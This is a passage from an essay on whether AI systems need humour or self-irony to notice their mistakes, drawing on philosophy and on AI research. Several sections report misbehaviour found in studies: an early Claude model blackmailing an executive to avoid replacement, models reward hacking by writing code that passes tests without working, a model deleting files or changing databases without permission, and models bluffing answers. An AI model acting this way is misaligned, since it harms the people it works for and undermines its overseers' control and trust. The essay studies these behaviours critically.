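Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that laughter is "sudden glory". On this view, which later writers call the superiority theory, people laugh when they suddenly feel superior to somebody else or to what *Philosophy of Humor* (Kramer, 2022) calls "a former version of ourselves". Hobbes added that people laugh at their past follies only if the memory brings no dishonour in the present, a condition similar to the fifth one in *Inside Jokes*.

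This kind of laughter requires a memory of one's mistakes and a standard by which they now look foolish, but it doesn't require any doubt about one's current judgement. A man may laugh at the money he lost last year on a bet he was sure he would win, while staking this year's savings on another. A machine that recorded its old errors and rated its latest version above all the earlier ones would have most of what Hobbes described, and might be as overconfident as before.

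The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought that people laugh at rigidity. In *Laughter* (1900), he described the comic as "something mechanical encrusted on the living". In one of his examples, customs officers bravely went out to help the passengers of a ship wrecked near Dieppe, and began by asking whether they had anything to declare. The officers were following a rule that made sense on ordinary days. The hospital program was similarly rigid when it sent the old woman to the end of the queue.

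Bergson held that comic people don't see themselves as others see them, and that society corrects them by laughing. A miser who saw that everyone was laughing at his meanness would change his ways, or at least hide them better. Self-irony would let him laugh at himself before anybody else did. This ability would be valuable in a machine, because machines tend to carry on with a routine after the situation has changed. But a machine trained to avoid looking ridiculous might simply learn what its examiners laugh at, like the miser who only hides his meanness.

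Bergson also thought that laughter usually requires a momentary absence of feeling, since it is hard to laugh at someone while pitying him. He presumably did not mean that mirth itself must be absent. If he was right, a lack of pity or fear does not prevent someone from seeing what is funny, which fits Elliot's case.

In "The Absurd" (1971), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that a situation is absurd when what people are trying to do clashes conspicuously with reality, as when someone makes a complicated speech in favour of a motion that has already passed. He thought that human life as a whole is absurd because of a clash inside each person. People cannot help taking their jobs, quarrels and appearance seriously, but they can also step back and watch themselves doing so, and then everything they care about looks arbitrary or open to doubt. Nagel thought a mouse's life is not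 absurd, because a mouse cannot step back and see itself in this way.

Nagel thought that people who step back and look at their lives from outside find neither a better purpose nor a final justification. They go back to living those lives, still seriously but with some irony. He recommended this irony over despair or heroic defiance. It is very nearly the kind of self-irony relevant here, because the person doubts an aim without abandoning it.

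The ability to laugh at oneself may also improve judgement less than one would hope. The machine that wanted to cover a country with paper clips could step back, see that no argument would persuade anyone else to want this, and then go back to making paper clips, as Nagel's people return to their jobs. To change course, it would need some other aim or standard that gave it a reason to act on its doubt.

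Minsky was more suspicious of this sort of questioning. He asked how anyone could decide that a goal is worthwhile without already knowing what is worthwhile, and feared that machines able to set their own problems would get stuck in circular reasoning about it. He thought that people learn to dismiss such questions as nonsense, with the help of jokes. In one, a person says that life is like a bridge, another asks in what way, and the first replies, "How should I know?" He suspected that evolution blocks the mind from examining its highest goals "to keep the logical bull out of the teleological china shop". So on Minsky's theory, humour that protects a mind from bad reasoning also protects its purposes from scrutiny, as it probably does when people laugh off a serious question about what they are doing.

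### Hietalahti's five conditions

The Finnish philosopher Jarno Hietalahti has worked out what laughing at oneself would require of a machine. Hietalahti (2021), in *Laughing with machines*, begins with Data, an android in *Star Trek* who can define a joke and copy a comedian's routine exactly, but whose shipmates don't find him funny except by accident. Hietalahti thinks that telling jokes and laughing at the right moment are not enough for a sense of humour. He proposes five conditions, which he regards as necessary and possibly not sufficient:

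| Condition | What the machine must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Worldview | understand contexts |
| Self-consciousness | be aware of itself |
| Self-reflection | evaluate itself |
| Self-criticism | criticise itself |
| Losing control | go against its programming |

He argues that humour depends on things turning out differently from what people expect, so a being that knew everything could hardly find anything funny. He calls human beings "optimally flawed for humour" because they know enough to have expectations but too little for those expectations to be reliable. In his view, laughing at oneself is, at its best, a way of questioning one's view of the world in order to improve. He concluded in 2021 that the machines of the time did not have a sense of humour.

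Most of the list fits self-irony well. A machine has to understand a context to see that its own behaviour is out of place there, and it must be able to find fault with itself, not just measure its performance. Self-consciousness is harder to interpret, because it might mean that the machine keeps an accurate record of what it is doing or that it has conscious experience of itself. Only the first seems necessary for catching mistakes.

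Losing control is the strangest item on the list, because most people who work with machines try very hard to prevent it. Hietalahti takes the idea from the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who described laughter as a moment when people are no longer masters of themselves and their bodies take over. But someone helpless with laughter is not pursuing a plan of his own. He can barely stand up. If a machine did something similar it would stop working for a moment, much as Minsky thought laughter stops a line of reasoning, and this would usually be safe. (A machine flying an aeroplane should perhaps wait until it has landed.)

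Going against one's programming can mean two things. The machine may depart from the program that runs it, which is a breakdown that Turing would have called an error of functioning. Or it may set aside an instruction or aim that its designers gave it, which it could do while working perfectly. The nurses might have been grateful if the hospital program had set aside its ranking on the evening the old woman came in. But a program that could do that could also drop the ranking on a night when the ranking was right, and the staff would not know in advance which nights those were. Hietalahti recognises the risks. He mentions a robot comedian in the cartoon *South Park* that massacres its audience because it finds this hilarious, and the humour researcher Christian Hempelmann, who joked that it would be better not to give machines a sense of humour at all.

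Self-irony does not require disobedience. A person can find his own aim ridiculous and still pursue it, as Nagel recommended, or he can stop and ask somebody else. A machine could report that its instructions seem absurd in a particular case and wait for an answer. It would be acting as its designers intended, and the staff could predict that it would ask, even if they couldn't predict what about. Doubting one's programming, a phrase Hietalahti uses elsewhere in the article, is therefore a better condition than going against it.

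### Which of these jobs need mirth?

In these theories, the ability to laugh at oneself helps a mind detect its errors, want to look for them, or doubt its own aims. A machine might do any of these without the others.

A machine doesn't need mirth to detect an error. A program can check its answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding up the prices. If the ball costs ten cents and the bat a dollar more, the total is $1.20, not $1.10. Minsky's B-brain could detect, without amusement, that the same thought had recurred four times. Detection is difficult because the machine needs a second source of information that doesn't share the original mistake, such as a sum, a memory or another person's objection, and pleasure can't supply one. Experiments are needed to find out how often current AI systems catch their own mistakes.

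Mirth is more plausibly useful for getting a mind to look for errors. Dennett's brain needs a reward for checking because checking is tiring. A machine doesn't get tired, so its designers could just tell it to check, but each step in a long task rests on more assumptions than any machine has time to examine, and it has to choose among them. A reward for each error it catches would help it learn where errors are likely. If checks on dates turned up a mistake one time in ten, and checks on names only one time in a hundred, it would learn to spend more effort on dates. A value function does this sort of thing, using a number instead of pleasure.

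However, anyone who built such a reward would have to improve on the human version. By the fifth condition, mirth rewards people for finding mistakes that don't matter much. A machine with an exact copy of it would get a large reward for spotting a misleading pun and none for discovering that it had given a patient the wrong drug. People respond to serious mistakes like that with dread and dismay instead. The designers would do better to base the reward for catching a mistake on how much harm that prevented.

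The machine's designers would also have to stop it from earning the reward for correcting mistakes too easily. Dennett compares humour to chocolate cake, which exploits a taste for sweetness that evolved for other reasons. A comedian plants a false belief in listeners' minds so that they can enjoy removing it, and people pay for an evening of this although they leave with no fewer false beliefs than they had at the start. If Dennett is right about the origin of jokes, comedy is a very old example of what engineers call reward hacking, which means satisfying a measure of success without doing the task that the measure was for. A machine might do the same by making small mistakes in order to correct them.

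Doubting one's own aims is different again, because the facts alone can't show that an aim is wrong, as they can with a belief about sunglasses. The machine needs to allow that it may have the wrong aim, and it needs some source of evidence about which aim it ought to have. Mirth may make this easier for people, since admitting that one's life's work is slightly ridiculous is less painful if one can enjoy the thought. A machine that felt no pain at the admission wouldn't need the consolation. More doubt isn't always better, since a hospital program that constantly doubted its aims would not see any patients. LibreTexts' *I Laugh Because It's Absurd* connects humour with a healthy caution about what one knows, but also points out that the extreme sceptic, who is certain that he knows nothing, is a little comic himself.

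### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), an AI safety paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows how doubt about an aim could be useful without any humour. Comparing the game to self-irony is only an analogy.

In the game, a robot is considering an action and doesn't know whether the action is what its human user really wants. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or tell the human what it proposes and let her decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the hospital program is considering sending a patient home to free a bed. It thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that this would be a good thing, worth +10, and a probability of 0.2 that it would be a bad thing, worth −20. Keeping the patient in is worth 0. If the program goes ahead without asking, the average value is

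0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

This is better than doing nothing, so a program that considered only those two options would send the patient home. But suppose it asks a nurse who knows whether the patient would be safe there. She will agree in the good case and refuse in the bad one, so the average becomes

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Asking the nurse doubles the expected value, because it removes the 20 per cent chance of losing 20 points and changes nothing else. The program defers because it calculates that the nurse's veto is worth having, and it doesn't need to feel humble or fear being switched off to do so.

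Like a person with self-irony, the program acts on an aim while treating its own version of that aim as possibly mistaken. But its doubt covers only whether it has understood what people want, and it assumes that what they want is right. Nagel's doubt applies to the nurse's aims as well as the program's, so asking her would not resolve it.

The result also depends on how often the nurse is right. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever case it is, the average value of asking is 8 − 12e, which falls to 4 when e is one third. If she is wrong more often than that, the program does better by ignoring her. Counting the time she spends answering would also lower the value of asking.

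The value of asking depends even more on how sure the program is. If it put the probability of a good outcome at 0.99 instead of 0.8, going ahead would be worth 9.7 and asking a perfect nurse 9.9. It would then gain by asking only if the nurse was wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time, and few nurses are that reliable at the end of a double shift. If the program were completely certain, it would expect no gain from asking even a perfect nurse. A program certain that all that mattered was whether the old woman would survive the night would have sent her home with her son without asking about the bruises.

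## Can current AI systems understand jokes and notice their own mistakes?

It matters a great deal whether AI systems can tell when they may be wrong, because a system that is certain of its answer has no reason to check it with anyone. The error-finding theory of humour suggests that understanding jokes and noticing one's own mistakes are linked. But the theory is about people, and a machine might have one ability without the other.

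Tests of humour measure whether a system can recognise, explain or produce a joke, but not whether it feels amused. A system could pick the winner of every caption contest without enjoying any of the captions, just as a publisher can pick bestsellers she doesn't enjoy reading.

### Cartoon captions

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. Editors choose three finalists from thousands of entries, and readers vote for the winner. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned 14 years of these contests into three tests. In the matching test, a system has to pick a cartoon's caption from a list of five. The other four were finalists for different cartoons, so they are good jokes that don't fit this one. In the ranking test, the system chooses between a finalist and a less successful entry for the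 same cartoon. In the last test, it explains the joke.

One winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?" To understand it, a system has to notice that the mugs in the picture are unusually large and work out that filling them might take a whole cow's worth of milk.

The researchers gave some models the cartoons themselves and gave others descriptions written by people, with notes on what was odd about each scene. The second group included OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers added in 2023.

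| Test | Guessing | Best model shown the picture | GPT-4 given a description | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match caption to cartoon | 20% | 62.3% | 84.5% | 94.0% |
| Pick the crowd's favourite | 50% | 60.3% | 73.3% | 83.7% |
| Pick the editors' finalist | 50% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 64.6% |

GPT-4 predicted the editors' choices better than people did, but this is less impressive than it looks. A model that read only the captions, and knew nothing about the cartoons, scored 64.5 per cent, practically the same as the people. It evidently learned what sort of sentence the editors like. The matching test is better evidence of understanding, because there the same model did no better than guessing. (The human figures are rough, since they come from only three people, two of whom were among the researchers.)

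GPT-4 was weaker at explaining jokes. Judges preferred explanations written by a member of the research team to GPT-4's about 68 per cent of the time. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 wrongly identified the hole as the modern architecture. But models were improving quickly, and judges preferred GPT-4's explanations to the older GPT-3's in 93 per cent of comparisons.

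Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, trained models to work as professional caption writers do, by finding what is odd in the picture, finding a reading that makes sense of it, and judging how well the caption brings that reading out. In one example, a giant amoeba sits in an airline seat, and the model rules out four captions before choosing "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." The largest of these models picked the better of two captions 76.1 per cent of the time, ahead of non-expert people and every other model in the comparison, including OpenAI's o3. The human figure of about 74 per cent presumably combines results for the crowd's choices and the editors', because 83.7 and 64.6 average to about that.

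Experts are harder to beat. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) reports a similar contest between a specially trained model and five well-known caption experts. The model did slightly worse than the best of them, Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who co-wrote the review of *Inside Jokes*.

Vural and colleagues trained their model with a reward for getting jokes, which looks a little like mirth. The model earned points for choosing the right caption, and more if its reasoning picked out the relevant details and was in the style of a caption writer. But the reward depends on agreeing with the crowd, whereas mirth, in Hurley, Dennett and Adams's theory, depends on catching one's own mistake. The model also stops receiving points once training ends.

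### Puns with the pun removed

A system may do well on these tests by learning what jokes usually look like, without understanding them. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) checked for this by removing the double meaning from puns. In sentences such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", where "dragon" also sounds like "drag on", they replaced the punning word in four ways: with a word of similar meaning ("wyvern"), a synonym of the hidden phrase ("prolong"), similar-sounding nonsense ("brag gone") and a random word ("tick"). A system that understands puns should recognise that none of the resulting sentences is a pun.

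The seven models Zangari and Marcuzzo tested did well on familiar puns but often still found puns in sentences where the pun had been spoiled. GPT-4o, the best overall, was right about only 33 per cent of the sentences spoiled with a sound-alike and 59 per cent of those spoiled with a synonym for the hidden phrase. The models were right about more than 80 per cent of ordinary random sentences, so they weren't simply calling everything a pun. The researchers suspect that when a sentence resembled a familiar joke, the models silently repaired the pun and answered as if the joke were there.

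Familiar formulas also misled the models. "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest" is a pun, but a sentence can begin the same way and have no double meaning. On a collection of existing puns, 98 per cent of the sentences that GPT-4o labelled as puns were puns. On a set where half the sentences used these formulas without a pun, the figure fell to 80 per cent.

Some of this may be unfair to the models. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to brag gone" is close enough to the original that a generous listener might take it for a very bad pun, and Zangari and Marcuzzo accept that a few of their labels may be wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better. The mistake is still relevant to a theory that ties humour to catching false assumptions, because the models answered as if the usual word were there and failed to detect that it wasn't.

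### Writing jokes and being ironic

Scoring a joke that a system has written is harder, because someone has to decide whether it is funny. In 2026, SemEval, a yearly set of competitions for language software, included a task in which models wrote jokes and people judged them. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a report on one entry, approaches the task by modelling what an audience prefers. But a system can win a comparison between two jokes even if neither is funny.

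Tony Veale's *Me, Myself and Irony* (2025) examines whether a model can appreciate its own irony. Veale, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, asked GPT-4o-mini for a thousand ironic comparisons of the form "X is the Y of Z". One was "Lady Gaga is the Jane Austen of understatement". Irony of this kind sounds like praise but is too implausible for anyone to accept as praise, so Veale had the model rate each comparison from 0 to 100 for how positive and how believable it was. He combined the two:

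insincerity = positivity × (100 − believability) / 100

The Lady Gaga comparison received 50 for positivity and 10 for believability, which gives a score of 50 × 90 / 100 = 45. "Elon Musk is the Tony Stark of real-world innovation" received 90 for both, which gives 90 × 10 / 100 = 9. The model had also written a thousand comparisons without being told to be ironic. The formula distinguished these from the comparisons the model had written as irony much better than asking it directly how ironic each one was, which did little better than chance. The model seems to have had the information needed to recognise its own irony but been unable to use it when asked directly.

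Veale then set a stricter standard. A comparison had to score at least 60 for positivity and at most 30 for believability, and its ironic reading had to be much less flattering than its literal one. By the model's own ratings, only 5.46 per cent of its ironic comparisons passed, compared with 10.61 per cent of 2,196 comparisons that people had written on the web. When Meta's Llama 3.3 rated its own comparisons, 19.5 per cent passed.

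These percentages probably reflect the standard more than the irony. Nobody knows which of the human comparisons were meant ironically. Veale gives both "Conor McGregor is the Mother Teresa of sportsmanship" and the Lady Gaga comparison as good examples of irony, but both would fail because their positivity scores are too low. GPT-4o-mini gave the McGregor comparison only 10 for positivity, presumably because it recognised that the praise was insincere. A model that understands the insult is therefore more likely to fail the test than one that takes the compliment literally.

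Another of Veale's models reasoned at length before answering and criticised its own attempts, writing that "some of these don't fully capture the irony I was aiming for". This criticism did little to improve its comparisons, although it sounds like self-irony, or at least modesty. The model scored 12.5 per cent, well behind Llama, which answered without reasoning first. A model can learn to express self-doubt without getting better at correcting the faults it identifies.

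### Correcting one's own mistakes

A model may leave a mistake in its answer because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but fails to check. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), independent researcher Ken Tsui separates these causes by planting the same error in two places. In one version of a conversation, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's own reply begins with the wrong answer, and the model continues from there. The two versions differ only in who appears to have made the error.

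In Tsui's example, the model politely corrects the user. When the 3 appears as its own answer, it leaves it alone.

Tsui called this the self-correction blind spot and measured it as

1 − (share of right final answers after its "own" error) / (share after the user's error).

The blind spot is 75 per cent (1 − 20/80) if a model reaches the right answer 80 times in 100 when the error is the user's, and 20 times when the error is apparently its own. Tsui tested 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, on problems ranging from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions, and found an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent. He also found a blind spot in some commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, at 41.4 per cent.

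The models could correct the error when it came from somebody else, so they did not lack the knowledge. Tsui traced the problem to their training. Developers teach chat models to imitate polished answers, which seldom include false starts. He counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm", which often mark a change of mind. The typical example contained none in most of the ordinary training sets he examined, but 30 and 170 respectively in two sets that reasoning models had produced.

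Tsui reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3 per cent by adding the word "Wait" after the mistake. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B's share of correct answers rose from 4.5 to 79.3 per cent. He also trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. In two small models, he found a direction in their internal activity that reflected whether the error seemed to be in the model's own words or the user's. Steering the models along this direction, so that their own words were represented more like the user's, made them correct more errors.

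In these models, the word "Wait" seems to interrupt a bad line of reasoning, which is part of what Minsky thought laughter does for people.

Tsui planted the errors in his tests, so his figures do not measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. When he took errors that models had made themselves and showed them to the same models as someone else's, they caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent. At least that share of the errors therefore came from not checking. The rest may have come from ignorance, or from a mixture of the two. Models that reason before they answer had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better on errors presented as their own than on errors presented as the user's. Many leading systems now work this way, so the 64.5 per cent figure applies to a type of model that is going out of date.

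Tsui suggests that a system could also pass its work to a second AI as if someone else had done it. This would help with arithmetic mistakes. It would not have helped the old woman in the hospital queue, because a second copy of the program would have measured the same thing and reached the same result. The test covers errors that the model can recognise by a standard it already has. It does not cover doubting the standard itself, which is part of self-irony.

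### Why models bluff

A system that cannot check an answer can still say that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, explain this in two stages. A model first learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

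Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage that. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even if it is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who want a high score on such tests have a reason to produce a model that bluffs when it doesn't know the answer.

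Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should take points away for wrong answers and announce the penalty in advance. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75 per cent, that is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 here, which must be a slip, since the formula gives 3.) An answer that the model holds at 60 per cent confidence is then worth, on average,

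0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

The model should say "I don't know", which is worth 0. At 80 per cent confidence the same calculation gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer.

Kalai and colleagues point out that people who invent birthdays soon embarrass themselves and learn from it. Training can teach a model the same lesson by lowering its score for overconfident errors. This partly answers Iacoboni's complaint about systems without a body. The reason to avoid such errors comes from outside the model, but the model would still have learned to act on it.

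The penalty works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and a model is 90 per cent confident in answers that are right 60 per cent of the time. Based on that confidence, the model should gain an average of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points by answering, so it answers, but it actually loses an average of 0.6. The penalty gives developers a reason to improve calibration but does not itself improve it. The penalty also has to reflect the harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues would ideally set it that way, but they think this is impractical for general tests because the harm depends on who is using the answer and for what. A hospital could perhaps do it, though its staff would have to know which mistakes to count.

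### How well the remedy works

OpenAI's summary of the research, published in September 2025, shows both the progress and the problem by comparing two of the company's models on short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By the usual scoring, the older model wins by two points. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it would score 24 − 225 = −201 on a hundred questions, and the newer one would score 22 − 78 = −56. The newer model is much better at not answering when it would be wrong, but a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would still do better, with a score of 0. Nobody told either model about a penalty, so these results don't test Kalai and colleagues' proposal, but they do show that developers can greatly reduce wrong answers while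 losing very few right ones.

Mehul Damani and colleagues tested a related idea more directly in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). During training, their model had to state its confidence with each answer. It earned a point for being right but lost the square of the gap between its confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states 60 per cent confidence, and only 0.2 if it claims to be certain. Ordinary training that rewarded only right answers made calibration worse. The new reward made it much better without making the answers less accurate. This is good evidence that developers can use a penalty to discourage overconfidence without giving the model a feeling, at least for questions whose answers people can check.

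Asking a model to describe its own thinking is less reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. It had apparently learned this explanation from people, though it had developed its actual method by itself.

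Later that year, Lindsey tested whether models have direct access to their internal states. He added a vector representing a concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. That is too often to be luck, since the concept could have been almost anything, but not often enough to rely on. A hospital deciding how far to trust its program would do better to compare the program's stated confidence with its record than to ask it how it reached its conclusions.

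### Does skill at jokes predict skill at self-correction?

Tsui's study and Zangari and Marcuzzo's have two models in common, which is useful because neither Tsui nor the humour researchers gave their models both jokes and Tsui's test. One model is Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The other is a version of it that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on some 600,000 examples of reasoning, many of which include corrections.

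The extra training nearly eliminated the blind spot, which fell from 46, 69 and 32 per cent on Tsui's three sets of problems to 11, −3 and −5 per cent. It made little difference to how well models recognised puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo scored this out of 100, counting both misses and false alarms. On their newly collected puns, the score fell from 83.6 to 79.8, and on two other sets it changed by about a point or less, rising on one and falling on the other. So a model can become far better at correcting itself without becoming better at recognising puns.

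This is only one pair of models, and recognising puns is a small part of humour. It also doesn't show whether learning about jokes would help a model correct itself, which is closer to what Hurley, Dennett and Adams would predict. Researchers could find out by giving Tsui's test to Vural and colleagues' models before and after their training in cartoon captions. For comparison, they should give other copies the same amount of training on picture puzzles that aren't funny, because practice in step-by-step reasoning might reduce the blind spot by itself.

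## Do language models already have states that work like emotions?

Chatbots often write as if they were glad to help, sorry about a mistake, or alarmed by a dangerous plan. This shows very little by itself, since a model that learned from human writing would produce such sentences anyway, and Jefferson would have called them an easy contrivance. It is harder to tell whether something inside the model changes along with the words and affects what it does next, but researchers can investigate this by recording and altering the model's internal activity as it runs.

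Anthropic's research post *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) describes such an investigation of the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had reason to expect something like emotion in the model. Keeping track of emotion helps a model learn to predict human writing, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to play the character of a helpful assistant, but they can't specify how that character should behave in every situation. Anthropic suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people, like a method actor whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

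### How the researchers found the vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They asked Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters felt each emotion, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. The philosopher Iwan Williams explains in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) that they calculated a vector for each emotion by averaging the activity over the stories about it and subtracting the average over the stories about the others.

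Suppose the model's activity consisted of two numbers. If they averaged (7, 3) over the stories about fear and (4, 3) over the rest, the "afraid" vector would be the difference, (3, 0). To see how active this vector is in a new text, researchers measure how far the model's activity lies in its direction, which here depends only on the first number. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector while it runs. Adding half of it would turn (5, 1) into (6.5, 1). The arithmetic is the same in a real model, which has thousands of these numbers.

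The researchers first ran the vectors, which were made from stories, over a large collection of documents and found that each was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. To test whether the vectors responded only to emotional vocabulary, they then used prompts that differed only in a number. In one example, a user says how much Tylenol, a common painkiller, they have taken and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. The prompts contained no frightening words, so the "afraid" vector must have been responding to what the number meant.

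According to Williams, the main way the vectors differ from one another corresponds closely to how pleasant or unpleasant people rate the emotions (r = 0.81).

### Testing cause by steering

An emotion vector might be active before a model does something without helping to cause it, just as a car's fuel light comes on shortly before the car stops but doesn't make it stop. Steering tests this by activating the vector artificially, like switching on the fuel light by hand. If the model's behaviour changes, the vector can influence that behaviour.

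Anthropic's researchers first tried this on preferences. They offered the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to cheat old people out of their savings. The model tended to choose activities that made the vectors for pleasant emotions more active. When the researchers added one of those vectors while the model read an option, the model became more likely to choose that option.

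In one test of blackmail, the model plays an email assistant at an invented company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does so. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read other people's desperate emails, and its activation rose sharply as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail. Adding this vector made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it less common. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

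Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as though nervousness had been restraining the model. Williams points out that adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

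The researchers found a similar pattern when they gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists, so the code passed the tests but would not work on lists in general. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure, peaked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and fell once the tests had passed. Across a set of such tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

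The model's writing did not always reveal its state. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and filled its reasoning with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the reasoning looked composed and methodical.

These experiments provide good evidence that changing the state is enough to change the behaviour. If the added vectors had merely disrupted the model, "desperate" and "calm" should have had similar effects, but they had opposite effects on both blackmail and cheating. However, the experiments don't show that the behaviour depends on the state when nobody is steering the model.

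Those two things can come apart. Williams describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction inside Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, that tracked which tasks the model preferred. By adding it, they could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have avoided. But when they removed the direction, the model's ordinary choices hardly changed. Removing it is the nearest thing to a lesion in a machine, and this patient, unlike Elliot, went on choosing as before. (The steering also had no effect on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.)

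### When calm does harm

Results from Claude Mythos Preview suggest that developers would be mistaken to make their models as calm as possible, though they might conclude from the evidence on Sonnet 4.5 that they should. Mythos Preview is a more capable model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. The results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety.

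The researchers collected real sessions in which the model, working as a programming assistant, had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, or changing a live database when the user had only asked what was wrong. They cut off each transcript just before the harmful step and had the model continue from there with various vectors added. They used an earlier version of the model, in which the problem was worse.

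| Vectors added | Stopping to think first | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | less often | more often |
| Unpleasant emotions (frustration, paranoia) | more often | less often |
| Careful character traits (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | more often | less often |

The model was generally less likely to do damage if it stopped to think, apparently because thinking drew its attention to the risks. The same pattern appeared without steering. Just before destructive actions, the vectors for pleasant emotions were more active than in similar sessions where the model paused, and those for unpleasant emotions and careful traits were less active. Anthropic found the effect of the emotions somewhat unexpected and suggests a parallel with people, who brood and feel less able to act when they are in a bad mood.

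This is some of the best evidence so far that an emotion-like state can improve a machine's judgement. An unpleasant state made the model hesitate before doing something it couldn't undo, much as nervousness seemed to restrain the blackmailer. That resembles the brake that Iacoboni and Damasio think a body provides, although the model has no body. But the brake didn't have to be an emotion, since adding "analytical" worked too (last row of the table). Unpleasant emotions don't always act as a brake either, since desperation made Sonnet 4.5 cheat.

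### Emotions or situations?

The cosmologist Hiranya Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, offers another explanation of both sets of results. She suggests that the model may represent the structure of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo an action, and then do what usually follows in such a situation. Because people describe these situations in emotional words, a vector made from emotional stories will pick up part of this representation. Peiris thinks the emotion vectors may therefore be stand-ins for the model's representation of its situation.

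Steering with an emotion vector can change a model's behavior even if the vector is only a stand-in for the real cause. Suppose a model cheats because of a representation of running out of options, and the "desperate" vector overlaps with that representation by 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Adding 10 units of "desperate" also adds 6 units of running out of options, so the model cheats more. But if the representation of some other dangerous situation had no overlap with any of the 171 vectors, all the emotion readings could stay flat while the model did something harmful.

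Part of Peiris's evidence comes from the table above, where paranoia (an emotional state) and perfectionism (a character trait) both made the model more careful. She thinks the natural explanation is that both put it into a cautious, risk-aware situation. This is plausible, but different causes can have the same effect, as when fear or coffee keeps someone awake.

She also finds it strange that adding "desperate" could increase cheating without making the model sound desperate. If desperation caused the cheating, she argues, more of it should have made the model visibly desperate. That doesn't follow, since an embezzler can be desperate for money and still keep neat books.

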